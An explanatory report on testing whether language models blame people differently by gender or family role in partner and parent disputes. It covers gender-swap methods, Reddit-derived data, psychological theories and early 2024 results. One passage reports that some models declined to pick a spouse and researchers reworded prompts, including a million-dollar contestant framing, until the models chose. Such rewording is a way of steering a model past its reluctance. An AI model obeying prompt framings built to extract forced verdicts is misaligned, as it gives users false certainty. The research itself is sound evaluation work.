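# How language models assign blame by gender and family role in disputes between partners, spouses and parents

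## The question and how it is tested

People now ask large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, who is in the wrong in a quarrel at home, a question they used to take to a friend or an advice column. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to roughly 639,000 by filtering for unique users. About 6% of these sought advice on what to do in the user's own life, and 12% of that group concerned relationships. In such conversations the model usually has only the user's account. Researchers test whether the model assigns blame differently when the conduct in the story stays the same and only the gender or family position of the people changes.

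The tests give models disputes like this invented one from a 29-year-old man: "My girlfriend has a place on a master's course in another city and wants us both to move there. I said no. The rent is higher, she would have to borrow for the fees, and I doubt the degree will ever pay for itself. She enrolled anyway, dropped out after a month, and says I ruined it for her. Am I in the wrong?" In *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) gave four models a set of disputes that included a similar real post.

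The man who tells the story and asks for judgment is the narrator ("original poster" in Reddit studies). His girlfriend is the counter-party, and the model has only his description of her. The blame verdict is the model's statement of who is at fault. It may be a label, or a researcher may have to infer it from a paragraph of advice. Each person also has a relational role, which is their position in the relationship, such as wife, father, child or friend. This role doesn't depend on who tells the story, so a mother can be the narrator in one dispute and the counter-party in another.

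A gender swap changes only the gender of one or both parties in a dispute. A dispute between two people therefore has four versions, including the original. In the codes below, the narrator's letter comes first.

| Version | Narrator | Counter-party | The dispute in one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM | man | man | I (29m) won't move for my boyfriend's (27m) degree |
| MF | man | woman | I (29m) won't move for my girlfriend's (27f) degree |
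| FM | woman | man | I (29f) won't move for my boyfriend's (27m) degree |
| FF | woman | woman | I (29f) won't move for my girlfriend's (27f) degree |

Comparing MM with FM, or MF with FF, changes only the narrator's gender. Comparing MM with MF, or FM with FF, changes only the counter-party's. Comparing MF with FM, which most people would probably try first, changes both, so it's impossible to tell whose gender caused a difference between the two verdicts. For couples, changing one partner's gender also turns a different-sex couple into a same-sex couple or the reverse, so no comparison fully isolates the effect of one partner's gender.

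### Flips, noise and direction

A flip is a change of verdict between two versions of the same dispute. Gender is irrelevant to the quarrel about the degree, so a consistent judge would give all four versions the same verdict. But a model can also change its verdict when a researcher repeats the identical question. The share of verdicts that change this way is the noise floor, and a flip rate means little unless it is compared with that floor. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured the noise floor in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* by giving each of their four models every unaltered dispute three times.

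The direction in which verdicts change matters as much as how often they change. Suppose a model judges two versions of 1,000 disputes and changes its verdict on 100 of them. If 50 changes favour the woman and 50 favour the man, the model is inconsistent but shows no overall lean towards either. If 80 favour the woman and 20 favour the man, the net shift towards the woman is 60 disputes in 1,000, or six percentage points, and chance alone would rarely produce such an uneven split.

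A model shows a female-favouring asymmetry when it judges matched conduct more gently if a woman does it, or more harshly if it affects a woman. In the example, a model might blame the man who refuses to move and excuse the woman who does the same. Or it might excuse the refusal when it disappoints a boyfriend and condemn it when it disappoints a girlfriend. Both patterns favour women, but the first lowers the number of verdicts against narrators and the second raises it. A study that varied only the narrator's gender would miss the second pattern.

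Studies often report the size of such effects as an odds ratio, the factor by which a change multiplies the odds of an outcome. If the probability of blame is p, the odds are p/(1−p). If a model blames the narrator in 10% of disputes with a man and 20% of disputes with a woman, the odds rise from 0.11 to 0.25. The odds ratio is 2.25, although the percentage has only doubled. The gap between the two measures widens as blame becomes more common, so an odds ratio of nine does not mean nine times as many guilty verdicts.

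Two other manipulations use the same logic. One changes the relational role, so that the person who wants to study in another city becomes the narrator's mother or a friend who shares the flat. A different verdict there is harder to call a fault, since people owe different things to partners and to friends. The other, the narrator swap, retells the same dispute from the other party's side ("My boyfriend refused to move for my degree, and I had to drop out"). If a model blames the boyfriend and its judgment is stable, its label should change with the narrator, who is at fault when he tells the story and not at fault when she does. If it finds the narrator not at fault both times, its judgment of the boyfriend depends on who tells the story.

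### How researchers make the matched versions

Researchers usually have another language model do the rewriting. Sharma and colleagues instructed OpenAI's GPT-4o to make as few changes as possible, altering pronouns, age-and-gender tags, and words such as "girlfriend" or "daughter" but keeping the gender of bystanders. If a swap would make the pregnant character a man, GPT-4o was to move the pregnancy to the woman in the relationship, along with every symptom and complaint in the text. If a conflict made sense for one gender only, it was to return "shift not logical" instead of a story. Even successful swaps can include other small edits. Sharma and colleagues print all four versions of a post about a partner who drops used contact lenses around the home, and the three rewritten versions add an "an" that the original poster had left out.

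*Harsher on Male?* (2026) instead starts from templates with an aggressor and a victim. A model turns each template into a first-person account by the aggressor with no gendered words, and a fixed procedure then produces mirrored male and female versions of that account. Neither version is therefore an edited copy of the other, but the disputes are not taken from real life.

### The forum that supplies the disputes

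Much of the test material comes from r/AmItheAsshole, a forum on Reddit, a website of user-run discussion boards. Reagle (2025), in *A history of the advice genre on Reddit*, traces the forum to 2013, when the photographer Marc Beaulac wanted strangers to settle a row with a coworker about the office air conditioning and a larger forum kept rejecting the question. By August 2026 it had 24.5 million members. Users describe a conflict and ask whether they were "the asshole" in it. Others reply with a verdict and their reasons, and after 18 hours a bot tallies the comments and labels the post. Under the rules, commenters' main task is to "assign blame and pass judgment", and researchers want models to do the same.

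The labels are abbreviations. The shares in the table come from *amitheasshole flairs*, a count on Reagle's website that covers November 2022 to early April 2023. Manual decisions make up the remaining 1%. The last column gives the scheme that Sharma and colleagues use when they ask models to choose between two answers.

| Forum label | Who is at fault | Share of posts | Two-answer scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
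| YTA ("You're the Asshole") | the narrator | 16% | at fault |
| NTA ("Not the Asshole") | the other party | 72% | not at fault |
| ESH ("Everyone Sucks Here") | everyone | 4% | at fault |
| NAH ("No Assholes Here") | no one | 5% | not at fault |
| INFO | more information needed | 2% | not offered |

In its instructions to models, *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) defines NTA to mean that the narrator is not to blame and the other party is. A scheme that records only whether the narrator is at fault omits the judgment of the other party. If a model moves from NTA to NAH when the girlfriend becomes a boyfriend, it has stopped blaming the other party, but the recorded verdict is "not at fault" both times.

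Accepting that loss makes sense, at least for free answers, because people agree more often when they judge only whether the advice implicates the narrator. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people sort 100 pieces of free-form advice, a sample weighted towards ambiguous cases, into five categories of blame. The two agreed on 66.1% of them, compared with 88.7% on the simpler question.

Psychologists also study the forum. In *A large-scale investigation of everyday moral dilemmas*, Yudkin, Goodwin and colleagues (2025) analysed 369,161 posts and 11 million comments from it. They point out that moral psychology usually relies on hypothetical, often extreme cases involving strangers. On the forum, over 80% of posts involve an identifiable relationship, and mothers and boyfriends are among the most frequent, with more than 28,000 posts each. Narrators also tend to state age and gender in brackets,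 so swapping genders takes little editing.

Agreement among commenters indicates how clear a case is. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses 684,360 comments on 22,451 posts and scores each post from 0.5, where commenters split evenly, to 1.0, where they all agree. Sharma and colleagues keep only posts with at least 70% agreement, so that a flip is less likely to reflect a case on which people would also be divided.

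Some studies go further and treat the crowd's verdict as correct. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), for example, uses the top comment as a proxy for the correct verdict. A gender-swap test compares a model's verdict on a dispute with its verdict on a copy in which the genders are swapped, so it can expose a double standard without anyone having to settle who was right.

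The Reddit material has limits that matter particularly for family disputes. Reddit's users are young (44% are between 18 and 29) and write almost entirely in English. To see how much this matters, Yudkin and colleagues collected dilemmas from 510 people who matched the US census and had others rate them. These raters and the forum broadly agreed on which kinds of conduct to condemn most, with a correlation of 0.68 across 29 types of dilemma. This is reassuring about types of conduct, but it is little evidence about any single quarrel. According to Reagle, the forum's moderators also now exclude stories about romance, sex, health, revenge and violence. Couples still appear in large numbers, but researchers testing how models judge violence between partners have to find or write other material.

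### How a language model comes to give verdicts

A model's verdicts on these disputes come from two stages of training, not from programmed rules about who is to blame. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the first stage, pre-training, in which developers feed the model massive amounts of data; for text, the model learns to predict what comes next. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that the resulting base model reproduces the patterns of its training text indiscriminately. The second stage, post-training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of instructions and suitable responses. Then they collect preferences between answers, train a separate network (the reward model) to predict those preferences, and adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This second step is called reinforcement learning from human feedback,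 but the feedback can come from upvoted Reddit comments or other models as well as from hired raters. For example, Anthropic had Claude write two responses to each of a set of synthetic relationship scenarios, and a separate instance of Claude graded them against the company's written principles.

Either stage could introduce an asymmetry. People tend to see a person either as one who acts and deserves blame or as one who suffers, a habit psychologists call moral typecasting. If writers apply it unevenly to men and women, a model can pick up the pattern from their text, which includes Reddit posts. *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (Betti, Bajardi and De Francisci Morales, 2024) examined 33,421 posts on r/AmItheAsshole and found that the odds of a verdict against the poster were 2.21 times as high for men as for women. This may be because men post about worse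 behaviour. When the researchers paired posts by men and women about similar situations, most of the gap disappeared, except in the topic "friendship and relationships", where men still fared somewhat worse.

Among Betti and colleagues' best-matched pairs, which human raters found similar, men received a negative verdict 3 percentage points more often. The confidence interval runs from 10 points less often to 16 points more, so a sizable gap in either direction remains possible. The study also looked only at the poster's gender, so it doesn't show whether commenters judge conduct more harshly when it is directed at a woman. A large gap in the raw text might matter too, since a base model learns from the unmatched posts.

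Post-training could add a lean or reduce an existing one. Raters may prefer answers that take a woman's distress more seriously than a man's, and the reward model would then learn to score such answers higher. A model that grades other models can pass on its own lean in the same way. The verdict on the refusal to move looks the same whichever stage shaped it, so a swap test alone can't identify the source. That requires a further test, such as comparing the same model before and after post-training.

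The research addresses three questions. Do models judge the same conduct differently depending on a person's gender and role in the relationship, and if so, whom do they favour? Do swap tests measure that difference properly, given that an edit can change more than gender and a model can answer differently when a question is repeated? If the difference is real, does any known training method remove it?

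## What psychology says about perpetrators and victims, and what it predicts

Moral typecasting is the most direct reason to expect a verdict to change with gender. Gray and Wegner (2009) describe it in *Moral Typecasting*, a series of experiments on how people perceive those who do good or evil and those who receive it. They call a person who can do right or wrong a moral agent, and a person who can have right or wrong done to them a moral patient. Most adults are both, but a typical wrong involves one person doing something to another. For example, a missing object was stolen only if someone took it and the taking hurt someone.

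Gray and Wegner argued that observers carry these positions over from the event to the person. Observers find it harder to imagine the pain of someone they see as an agent, and harder to hold someone responsible if they see that person as a patient. Each position also implies the other, so observers who see someone suffering look for a person who caused it. In the quarrel about the master's degree, a reader who pictures the girlfriend mainly as the one who suffered would give less weight to her decisions to enrol and drop out, and more to her boyfriend's refusal to move.

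### The experiments behind typecasting

In the experiment closest to family life, 69 people read a story in which Sam pushes a tray of glasses off a table and a shard cuts Roger's leg. Pictures showed each of them as either 5 or 25 years old. Participants thought Sam was less responsible and had acted less intentionally when he was 5, and they thought Roger felt more pain when he was 5. These results fit the theory, but Gray and Wegner acknowledged that ordinary beliefs about children would also produce them.

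In one experiment, 78 people read about Michael and Jeffrey, who are alike except that Michael is genetically more sensitive to pain than Jeffrey. The two men steal a car together. Sensitivity to pain has no bearing on car theft, yet participants leaned towards holding Jeffrey more responsible. Their average answer was 4.41 on a seven-point scale where 1 meant "definitely Michael", 4 meant "can't decide" and 7 meant "definitely Jeffrey".

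The effect also worked in reverse, as people who took the lead seemed less sensitive to pain. When Jeffrey led a walkout to protest his company's new boss and Michael followed, participants gave Jeffrey more praise and thought that scalding coffee hurt him less than it hurt Michael (3.16 on the same scale). When Jeffrey took the lead in introducing polluting policies, they blamed him more and again thought he felt less pain (3.64).

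Quarrels between partners usually have a history, so it matters whether an earlier wrong affects how people judge a later one. Gray and Wegner told 101 people that Jeffrey hid cocaine in Michael's desk and got him fired. Participants then read that each man had short-changed a waitress. Although this wrong was the same for both men and unrelated to the firing, participants blamed Michael slightly less because of his earlier suffering (3.76, where 4 means equal blame).

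How responsible a person seems also depends on who else is in the story. In a further experiment, a schoolteacher called David shares a train cabin with either a decorated Red Cross pilot or an 11-year-old orphan, and the passengers overthrow a group of terrorists. David was the same in both versions, but on a four-point scale participants rated his responsibility for the revolt at 2.46 when he sat with the orphan and 2.07 when he sat with the pilot. If the same effect holds in domestic quarrels, the narrator will look more responsible when the other person seems more vulnerable.

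The experiments were small, with 30 to 112 participants recruited on and around a university campus, and most of the shifts were fractions of a scale point. Most of the experiments asked participants to compare two people directly, partly because Gray and Wegner had found in pretesting that some effects were harder to detect without a comparison. A gender-swap test normally shows the model one version of a dispute at a time, so even a model that copied human judgment exactly might show a weaker effect than the participants did.

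Sam, Roger, Michael, Jeffrey and David are also all male. The experiments that manipulated agency or vulnerability never varied gender, so typecasting predicts something about gender only if we also assume that people more readily see men as agents and women as patients.

### Wrongs as an agent, a patient and a harm

Gray and other collaborators extended typecasting into the theory of dyadic morality, on which people understand every wrong through one template: an intentional agent harms a vulnerable patient. Varshney (2026), in *An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality*, restates the theory in mathematical form without testing or defending it. In simplified notation, perceived wrongness W depends on three perceptions:

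W ∝ A × P × H

Here A is how intentional the agent seems, P is how vulnerable the patient seems, and H is how clearly the agent's action caused the harm. Varshney uses multiplication as a placeholder for a more general function, but it reflects the idea that a wrong needs all three. Smashing a rock isn't wrong, because a rock cannot suffer, so P is zero. On this theory, two people who reason in the same way can still disagree about a quarrel if one perceives more intent or vulnerability than the other.

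Typecasting adds a constraint within each person, which Varshney writes as A ∝ 1/P. The more vulnerable someone seems, the less intentional they seem, and vice versa. The theory also holds that people infer intent from harm. In a well-known example, a chief executive starts a programme purely for profit, knowing that it will affect the environment. People call the side effect intentional when it harms the environment and unintentional when it helps, although the executive is equally indifferent in both cases. Likewise, the worse the girlfriend's disappointment appears, the more deliberate her boyfriend's refusal may look.

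An example with invented numbers shows how gender could affect blame. Suppose a reader perceives 10% less intent in a woman than in a man who does the same thing, and 20% more vulnerability in a woman than in a man who suffers the same thing. If the perceived wrong, W, is proportional to both intent and vulnerability, and is 1 when a man wrongs a man, then it is 0.9 when a woman wrongs a man, 1.2 when a man wrongs a woman, and 1.08 when a woman wrongs a woman. These two modest biases would make W a third higher when a man wrongs a woman than when a woman wrongs a man.

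### Evidence that people typecast by gender

Reynolds, Howard and colleagues (2020), in *Man up and take it*, tested the missing premise in six studies with 3,137 participants in four countries. The first two studies examined which gender people imagine as perpetrator and as victim. In Study 1, participants read about harm at work without learning anyone's gender and tended to assume the harmed person was a woman, especially when the text used the word "victim". Those who made this assumption also felt more warmly towards her. *It's easier to blame men than to see men as victims*, a plain-language account of the research from the Centre for Male Psychology, gives the example of a surgeon who bullies a trainee. The Centre advocates for more attention to men's psychology, but the account describes the research team's own work.

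In Study 2, participants watched interactions between animated triangles instead of people. As Graso and Reynolds (2024) summarise in *A feminine advantage in the domain of harm*, the more participants saw a triangle as a victim, the more likely they were to call it female, and the more they saw it as a perpetrator, the more likely they were to call it male. This is good evidence of an association between gender and moral role, but it doesn't yet show that people judge the same conduct differently depending on gender.

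Studies 3 to 5 come closer to a gender swap. In Study 3, a male and a female employee made identical claims of harassment, and participants saw the woman as more of a victim. Study 4 used an ambiguous joke between colleagues. Participants expected the joke to cause a woman more pain than a man, and they prescribed harsher punishment when a man had told it. According to the plain-language account, they were also less willing to forgive the man, work with him or nominate him for a leadership position. In Study 5, participants considered managers less moral when they fired women than when they fired men. Study 6 found that the possibility of gender discrimination strengthened the mental link between women and victimhood.

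The joke and the firings correspond to the two parts of a swap test, one changing the actor's gender and the other the gender of those harmed. People punish the man who tells the joke more harshly, and they judge managers more harshly for firing women. Both effects favour women.

In one study from *The Gender Vilification Gap*, a related conference poster by Howard, Aquino and colleagues, 394 people judged a personnel manager who refused a candidate a second interview because of a stereotype about the candidate's gender. They judged a male manager more harshly than a female one, but the candidate was always of the opposite sex, so the harsher judgment could reflect sympathy for the woman he turned away. Another study, with 1,913 participants, avoided this problem by testing all four gender combinations of a joke's teller and hearer, as a full set of swapped disputes would. The poster and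 the 2020 paper share three authors and both include a study of an offensive joke, so they are better treated as one line of research than as independent confirmation.

Graso and Reynolds suggest that people link men with the agent's position partly because of stereotypes of men as powerful and less warm. Gray and Wegner's results make power a doubtful explanation. They asked participants to compare the chief executive of a software company with a nursing-home worker who secretly enjoys hurting people. Participants considered the executive more powerful, determined and dominant, but thought he was more likely to be the victim of a murderer on the loose. Only the capacity to do moral good or evil made a person harder to picture as a victim. So typecasting disadvantages men only if people associate men with harm in particular.

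Graso and Reynolds also suggest why gender might affect blame. Men commit most physical violence, and when men and women fight, women are more likely to be injured because of differences in size and strength. A reader who doesn't know whether a joke was malicious or a shove was meant to hurt may guess from what men and women typically do. Gender would then matter most when a story leaves intent or danger unclear, and least when the narrator describes exactly what happened and why. Favoring one gender would also be harder to justify in a quarrel about moving house, where statistics about violence are irrelevant, than in a story about fear at home.

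### Rival explanations

Other accounts also predict more favourable treatment of women, but for different reasons, and one predicts the opposite. The women-are-wonderful effect, named by Alice Eagly and Antonio Mladinic in 1994, is the finding that people hold more positive views of women than of men. In *Moral Goodness is Gendered*, a manuscript on the website of a Boston College laboratory, 492 American participants rated "the average woman" and "the average man" on moral traits such as fairness, loyalty and kindness, and gave the woman 11.5 points more on a 100-point scale. If a model learns to associate women with goodness in this way, it may give a woman the benefit of the doubt whether or not it also associates her with vulnerability.

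Moral chivalry is a norm that people should protect women from harm. In *Moral Chivalry*, FeldmanHall, Dalgleish and colleagues (2016) asked 50 people whether they would push a man or a woman off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, and 88% chose the man. As with typecasting, the preference barely showed when people judged only one person each. In a separate sample of 152 people asked about a single bystander, willingness to push averaged 3.3 on a ten-point scale for a man, 3.0 for a woman and 4.3 for a person of unstated gender.

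Separate judgments did differ in a second experiment, which used real money. Each of 57 British participants received £20 and could spend it to reduce the electric shocks that another person would receive. Those who watched a woman receive the shocks kept £8.76 on average, while those who watched a man kept £12.54. This was probably not because participants liked the woman more, since independent raters found the man more attractive and approachable. But the experiment used only one man and one woman, so something else about them could have contributed.

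In follow-up studies with 352 people, participants said that society considers it less fair to harm a woman than a man and that women tolerate less pain. They found the scenario equally upsetting whether a man or a woman received the shocks. FeldmanHall and colleagues concluded that social norms explain the behaviour better than feelings do. The norm also seems to apply outside emergencies. *Worth the Risk?* (2023) reports that people more readily accept the harmful side effects of medical, educational and other interventions when men, rather than women, suffer them.

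Graso and Reynolds suggest that such norms evolved because groups that protected women of childbearing age would have grown faster. They cite a study in which the preference for saving a woman disappeared when the people at risk were past middle age. If models' training text has the same pattern, swapping the genders should have more effect on how a model assigns blame when the couple are in their twenties than when they are grandparents.

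Benevolent sexism is the belief, held to different degrees, that women, unlike men, are pure and good and need protecting. It predicts sympathy for a woman who fits this picture, but it also sets a standard that a woman can fail to meet. A wife might get more credit than her husband would for nursing his mother, and more blame for refusing.

Women who fail to meet that standard face what researchers call backlash, which *Behind Closed Doors* (2026) describes as the social and economic penalties for acting assertively or failing to show warmth. The paper also describes a stereotype that contradicts the flattering one: that women, especially successful women, are manipulative and vindictive. A large body of human writing used to train a model will contain both stereotypes.

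### Evidence against a simple lean towards women

Zedlacher and Yanagida (2023), in *Gender biases in attributions of blame for workplace mistreatment*, found signs of backlash. They showed 880 members of the Austrian workforce videos in which actors insulted a colleague or excluded one from lunch, and varied the gender of both the perpetrator and the target. Viewers felt more anger at female perpetrators than at male ones and thought the women had acted more deliberately. This gap appeared when a woman excluded another woman, but not when the target was a man.

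This is hard to reconcile with Reynolds and colleagues' finding that people punish men more harshly. The type of conduct may explain part of the disagreement. Leaving a colleague out of lunch shows a lack of warmth, which people expect more of women, while telling a colleague an off-colour joke breaks a different expectation. If so, whether a study finds harsher judgment of men or women will depend on which quarrels the researcher collects.

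*Moral Goodness is Gendered* provides a second piece of contrary evidence. In the study, 1,604 people rated the morality of the average man or the average woman from 0 to 100. They were then told that this person had committed a moderately serious wrong, such as stealing from a coffee shop's tip jar, and rated the person again. Ratings fell by 34.3 points for the woman and 28.5 for the man, and the researchers conclude that a single transgression lowers a woman's moral standing more than a man's.

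But the woman had started 8.5 points higher. Subtracting the falls from the starting points leaves her about 2.6 points above the man after the same theft. The result therefore predicts that women will be at a disadvantage if a researcher measures how far an opinion drops, but slightly ahead if the researcher measures the final judgment. A blame verdict is more like the final judgment, since the model doesn't rate the narrator before it reads the story.

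Evidence from actual quarrels supports a general lean even less. In the matched Reddit posts that Betti and colleagues compared, men drew harsher verdicts only in stories about friendship and relationships. Most couples consist of a man and a woman, so when two matched posts about relationships differ in the narrator's gender, they will often differ in the partner's gender too. Commenters may judge these men more harshly because they are men, or because the people they upset are women.

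None of this research shows that a model will judge as people do, and recent models differ widely even on a question built around the norm of protecting women. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) asked ten models whether it is acceptable to abuse or torture a man or a woman to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. On a seven-point scale of agreement, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 averaged 6.10 for abusing a man and 1.04 for abusing a woman, with a similar gap for torture. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 7.00 for abusing a man and 1.48 for abusing a woman, but 7.00 for torturing either. Three other models gave the same answer to every version.

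Bolzoni and Capraro included torture because public debate ties it less closely to gender than it does abuse. A general reluctance to see women harmed should affect answers to both the abuse and torture questions. GPT-5.5 shows this pattern, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 shows a gap only on the abuse question, where the wording recalls violence against women. A single psychological theory is unlikely to describe all models, so it helps to state each theory's predictions in a way that researchers can test on each model.

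### From the theories to an equation

The four versions of a dispute make this possible. Let F_n equal 1 if the narrator is a woman and 0 if the narrator is a man, and let F_c do the same for the counter-party. Then:

log-odds(narrator blamed) = b0 + b1·F_n + b2·F_c + b3·F_n·F_c

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The term b0 is the log-odds when both people are men. The coefficient b1 is the change when only the narrator becomes a woman, and b2 is the change when only the counter-party does. The coefficient b3 applies when both are women, and it measures how much the combined change differs from the sum of b1 and b2. Raising e to the power of b1 or b2 gives an odds ratio.

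The next table works through an invented model with b1 = −0.3, b2 = +0.4 and b3 = 0, which blames the narrator in 20% of disputes between men.

| Version | Narrator and counter-party | Terms added | Log-odds | Narrator blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM | man, man | b0 | −1.39 | 20% |
| FM | woman, man | b0 + b1 | −1.69 | 16% |
| MF | man, woman | b0 + b2 | −0.99 | 27% |
| FF | woman, woman | b0 + b1 + b2 + b3 | −1.29 | 22% |

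Both leanings favour women. The two same-sex versions differ by only two percentage points because the leanings nearly cancel out. They add up between the different-sex versions, so the odds of blame are twice as high for the man who wrongs a woman as for the woman who wrongs a man. A researcher who tested only one of these pairs would conclude that the model is almost fair or strongly biased, depending on the pair.

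The sign of the effect a theory predicts can depend on who did the harm. In some disputes the narrator is accused, as when the man refuses to move. In others the narrator complains about the counter-party's behavior and asks whether it was wrong to object. The table gives the predicted signs for both situations, and a zero means that the theory gives no reason to expect an effect.

| Account | b1 when the narrator did the harm | b2 when the narrator did the harm | b1 when the counter-party did the harm | b2 when the counter-party did the harm |
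|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typecasting by gender | − | + | − | + |
| Women-are-wonderful | − | + | − | + |
| Moral chivalry | 0 | + | − | 0 |
| Benevolent sexism | −, but + if she fails the ideal | + | − | +, but − if she fails the ideal |
| Backlash | + if she acts coldly | 0 | 0 | − if she acts coldly |

None of these researchers made predictions about a narrator who asks a machine for a verdict, so every sign in the table is an inference. The inferences about a narrator who did the harm are better supported. Reynolds and colleagues found harsher responses both to male perpetrators and to people who harmed women, which correspond to a negative b1 and a positive b2. Zedlacher and Yanagida found more anger at female perpetrators, which corresponds to a positive b1. The participants in these studies all judged workplace events that researchers had described or filmed, whereas a model is usually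 given an account by one of the parties.

The inferences about a counter-party who did the harm also assume that a reader who blames one person less will blame the other more. This assumption can fail because a model that stops blaming a girlfriend may conclude that nobody is at fault, and labels with only two answers miss that change. The signs in the last column should therefore be harder to detect than those for a narrator who did the harm, even if the theories are right.

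The table also shows where the theories' predictions differ. Chivalry concerns only the victim, so the counter-party's gender should matter when the narrator does the harm, and the narrator's when the counter-party does. Typecasting predicts that both people's genders matter in both situations. Backlash should appear only when the conduct is cold or unhelpful, so averaging across all types of quarrel could hide it. Such predictions can be tested on a set of 11,270 Reddit disputes that exists in all four versions.

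### Two women, two men

The coefficient b3 also distinguishes some of the accounts. If wrongness is a product, as in W ∝ A × P × H, its logarithm is a sum, so the effects of the two genders add. Dyadic morality therefore predicts b3 = 0, provided that the log-odds of blame rise linearly with the logarithm of perceived wrongness.

Chivalry might make b3 negative. Participants told FeldmanHall and colleagues that society expects men to protect women, and only a man breaks that expectation by hurting a woman. Zedlacher and Yanagida's results suggest a positive b3, since their viewers reacted most distinctively to women who mistreated women. Both predictions are again inferences from human studies.

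For couples, b3 also measures whether a model treats same-sex couples differently from different-sex couples. It equals the sum of the log-odds for the same-sex versions (MM and FF) minus the sum for the different-sex versions (MF and FM). If a model is more lenient toward same-sex couples, b3 will be negative even when neither partner's gender matters by itself. That leniency will also distort b1 and b2, because each compares a different-sex couple with a male couple.

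Averaging the two comparisons that change only the narrator's gender, FM against MM and FF against MF, solves this problem. Their mean is b1 + b3/2, and any fixed allowance for same-sex couples cancels because it enters the two comparisons with opposite signs. Averaging the two comparisons that change only the counter-party's gender likewise gives b2 + b3/2. This assumes that a model treats pairs of men and pairs of women alike, which people may not do. *Victim framing shapes attitudes across diverse contexts* (2026) reports that describing someone as a victim of a same-sex assault moved opinions more when both people were men. The paper mentions typecasting as a possible reason, but also that the difference may be due to chance.

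### Ratings of agency and vulnerability

Typecasting and the women-are-wonderful effect predict the same signs throughout the table, so to distinguish them a researcher could ask the model to rate each person's responsibility, intent, suffering and character as well as give a verdict. If typecasting drives the verdict, changing a man to a woman should lower the ratings of responsibility and intent and raise the rating of suffering, and disputes with larger shifts in these ratings should also show larger shifts in blame. If the verdict merely reflects a more favorable view of women, their character ratings should rise without that trade-off.

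Varshney recommends measuring such perceptions in context instead of averaging them across all situations. For a domestic quarrel, that means asking how much a particular girlfriend suffered from a particular refusal. A model may deny that women in general are more vulnerable than men and still describe the woman in a story as more hurt.

Judgments of good deeds offer another way to separate the two accounts. Gray and Wegner found that typecasting reduces credit as well as blame. Their participants held a man with a severe mental disability less responsible than another man for killing and stealing, but also for defusing a bomb and rescuing hostages. A model that typecasts by gender should therefore give a woman less credit than a man for the same generous act towards a partner, whereas the women-are-wonderful effect gives no reason to expect this. This too is an inference, and ordinary disputes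 would rarely test it, because few people ask a forum to judge their generous acts.

Typecasting also predicts that narrators of either gender will be blamed less if they dwell on their own suffering. Gray and Wegner remark that presenting oneself as a moral patient can be an effective way to avoid condemnation. In a one-sided account, the narrator chooses whose pain to describe. Men's and women's stories may therefore receive different verdicts because they describe distress differently, which is one reason to edit a single story instead of comparing what men and women write.

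### Parents and children

The experiment with the tray of glasses is the only one of these studies that bears on parents and children, and it does so only indirectly, because its story states no family tie between the two people. Participants saw the five-year-old as less responsible for harm and more sensitive to it than the adult. If a model judges the same way, it will probably blame a parent who shouts at a small child more than a small child who shouts at a parent. A verdict that confirmed this prediction would not show bias, because parents have duties to small children that the children do not have to them, and a five-year-old is less able to foresee consequences.

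The prediction becomes less certain as the child grows up. Many family disputes are between an adult narrator and a parent, and neither has a small child's claim to protection. Typecasting then depends on which of them looks more vulnerable. A reader would probably cast a 25-year-old who asks a healthy parent for rent money as the victim, and a 50-year-old who wants to move a frail parent into a care home as the perpetrator, though both are the child in the dispute. Any test that treats "parent" as a single role will mix such cases.

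The accounts make opposite predictions about mothers. Suppose a parent refuses to look after a sick child in order to keep a work appointment. Typecasting by gender predicts more blame for the father, because people see men more as agents and the child is equally vulnerable whichever parent refuses. Backlash predicts more blame for the mother, because people expect warmth and care from her above all. Benevolent sexism also predicts more blame for her once she fails the ideal. Swapping the parent's gender in many stories like this one would show which expectation a model had learned more strongly.

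## Which spouse is right: the first tests, from 2024

Levy, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Bias in Decision-Making with Large Language Models*, ran one of the first tests of how language models settle quarrels between spouses. They described each dispute in a few sentences to thirteen models and asked which spouse was right. All thirteen models are long superseded. OpenAI withdrew text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 in January 2024, and OpenAI (2026) retired GPT-4o, one of the newest in the group, from ChatGPT in February 2026. The scores are therefore useful as a historical baseline but don't show how current chatbots would answer.

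The 29 disputes cover eight topics: childcare, chores, cooking, sex, friends, money, having and raising children, and the general running of the household. Levy and colleagues drew on a World Health Organization questionnaire about women's health and domestic violence to write the disputes. In a typical one, one spouse wants to watch television after dinner and the other wants help with the dishes.

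Levy and colleagues used names to indicate gender because they expected that stating it outright might set off the models' safety training. They chose ten women's names (such as Emma), ten men's (Henry) and ten neutral ones (Robin). Each spouse could have any of the three kinds of name, giving nine ordered combinations. With 20 pairs of names for each combination, the 29 disputes became 29 × 9 × 20 = 5,220 prompts.

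Every prompt ended with the question of who was right and an instruction to select 1 or 2. Some models declined to choose or favored neither spouse, so the researchers reworded the question until they got a choice. One rewording described a contestant who would win a million dollars for the right answer. The results therefore include no verdicts that both spouses have a point, even though that is often the sensible answer in a dispute about dishes.

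### The bias score as a plain share

Levy and colleagues scored each answer −1 if the model chose the first-named spouse and +1 if it chose the second. Let S(M,W) be the average score when the first spouse is a man and the second a woman, and S(W,M) the average when the same names trade places. The bias score is the difference:

B(W,M) = S(M,W) − S(W,M)

The subtraction removes influences unrelated to gender. If a model tends to pick whichever name comes second, or if the second spouse has the better case, both averages rise equally, so the difference stays the same.

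The score runs from −2 to 2, which makes it hard to read, but it converts easily. Suppose a model chooses the woman with probability p₁ when she comes first and p₂ when she comes second. Then S(W,M) = 1 − 2p₁ and S(M,W) = 2p₂ − 1, so:

B = 2p₁ + 2p₂ − 2 = 4p − 2

Here p is the average of p₁ and p₂, and p = (B + 2)/4. GPT-4o's score of 0.386 means it chose the woman about 60% of the time, and text-davinci-002's score of 1.269 means about 82%. The average across the thirteen models is 64%.

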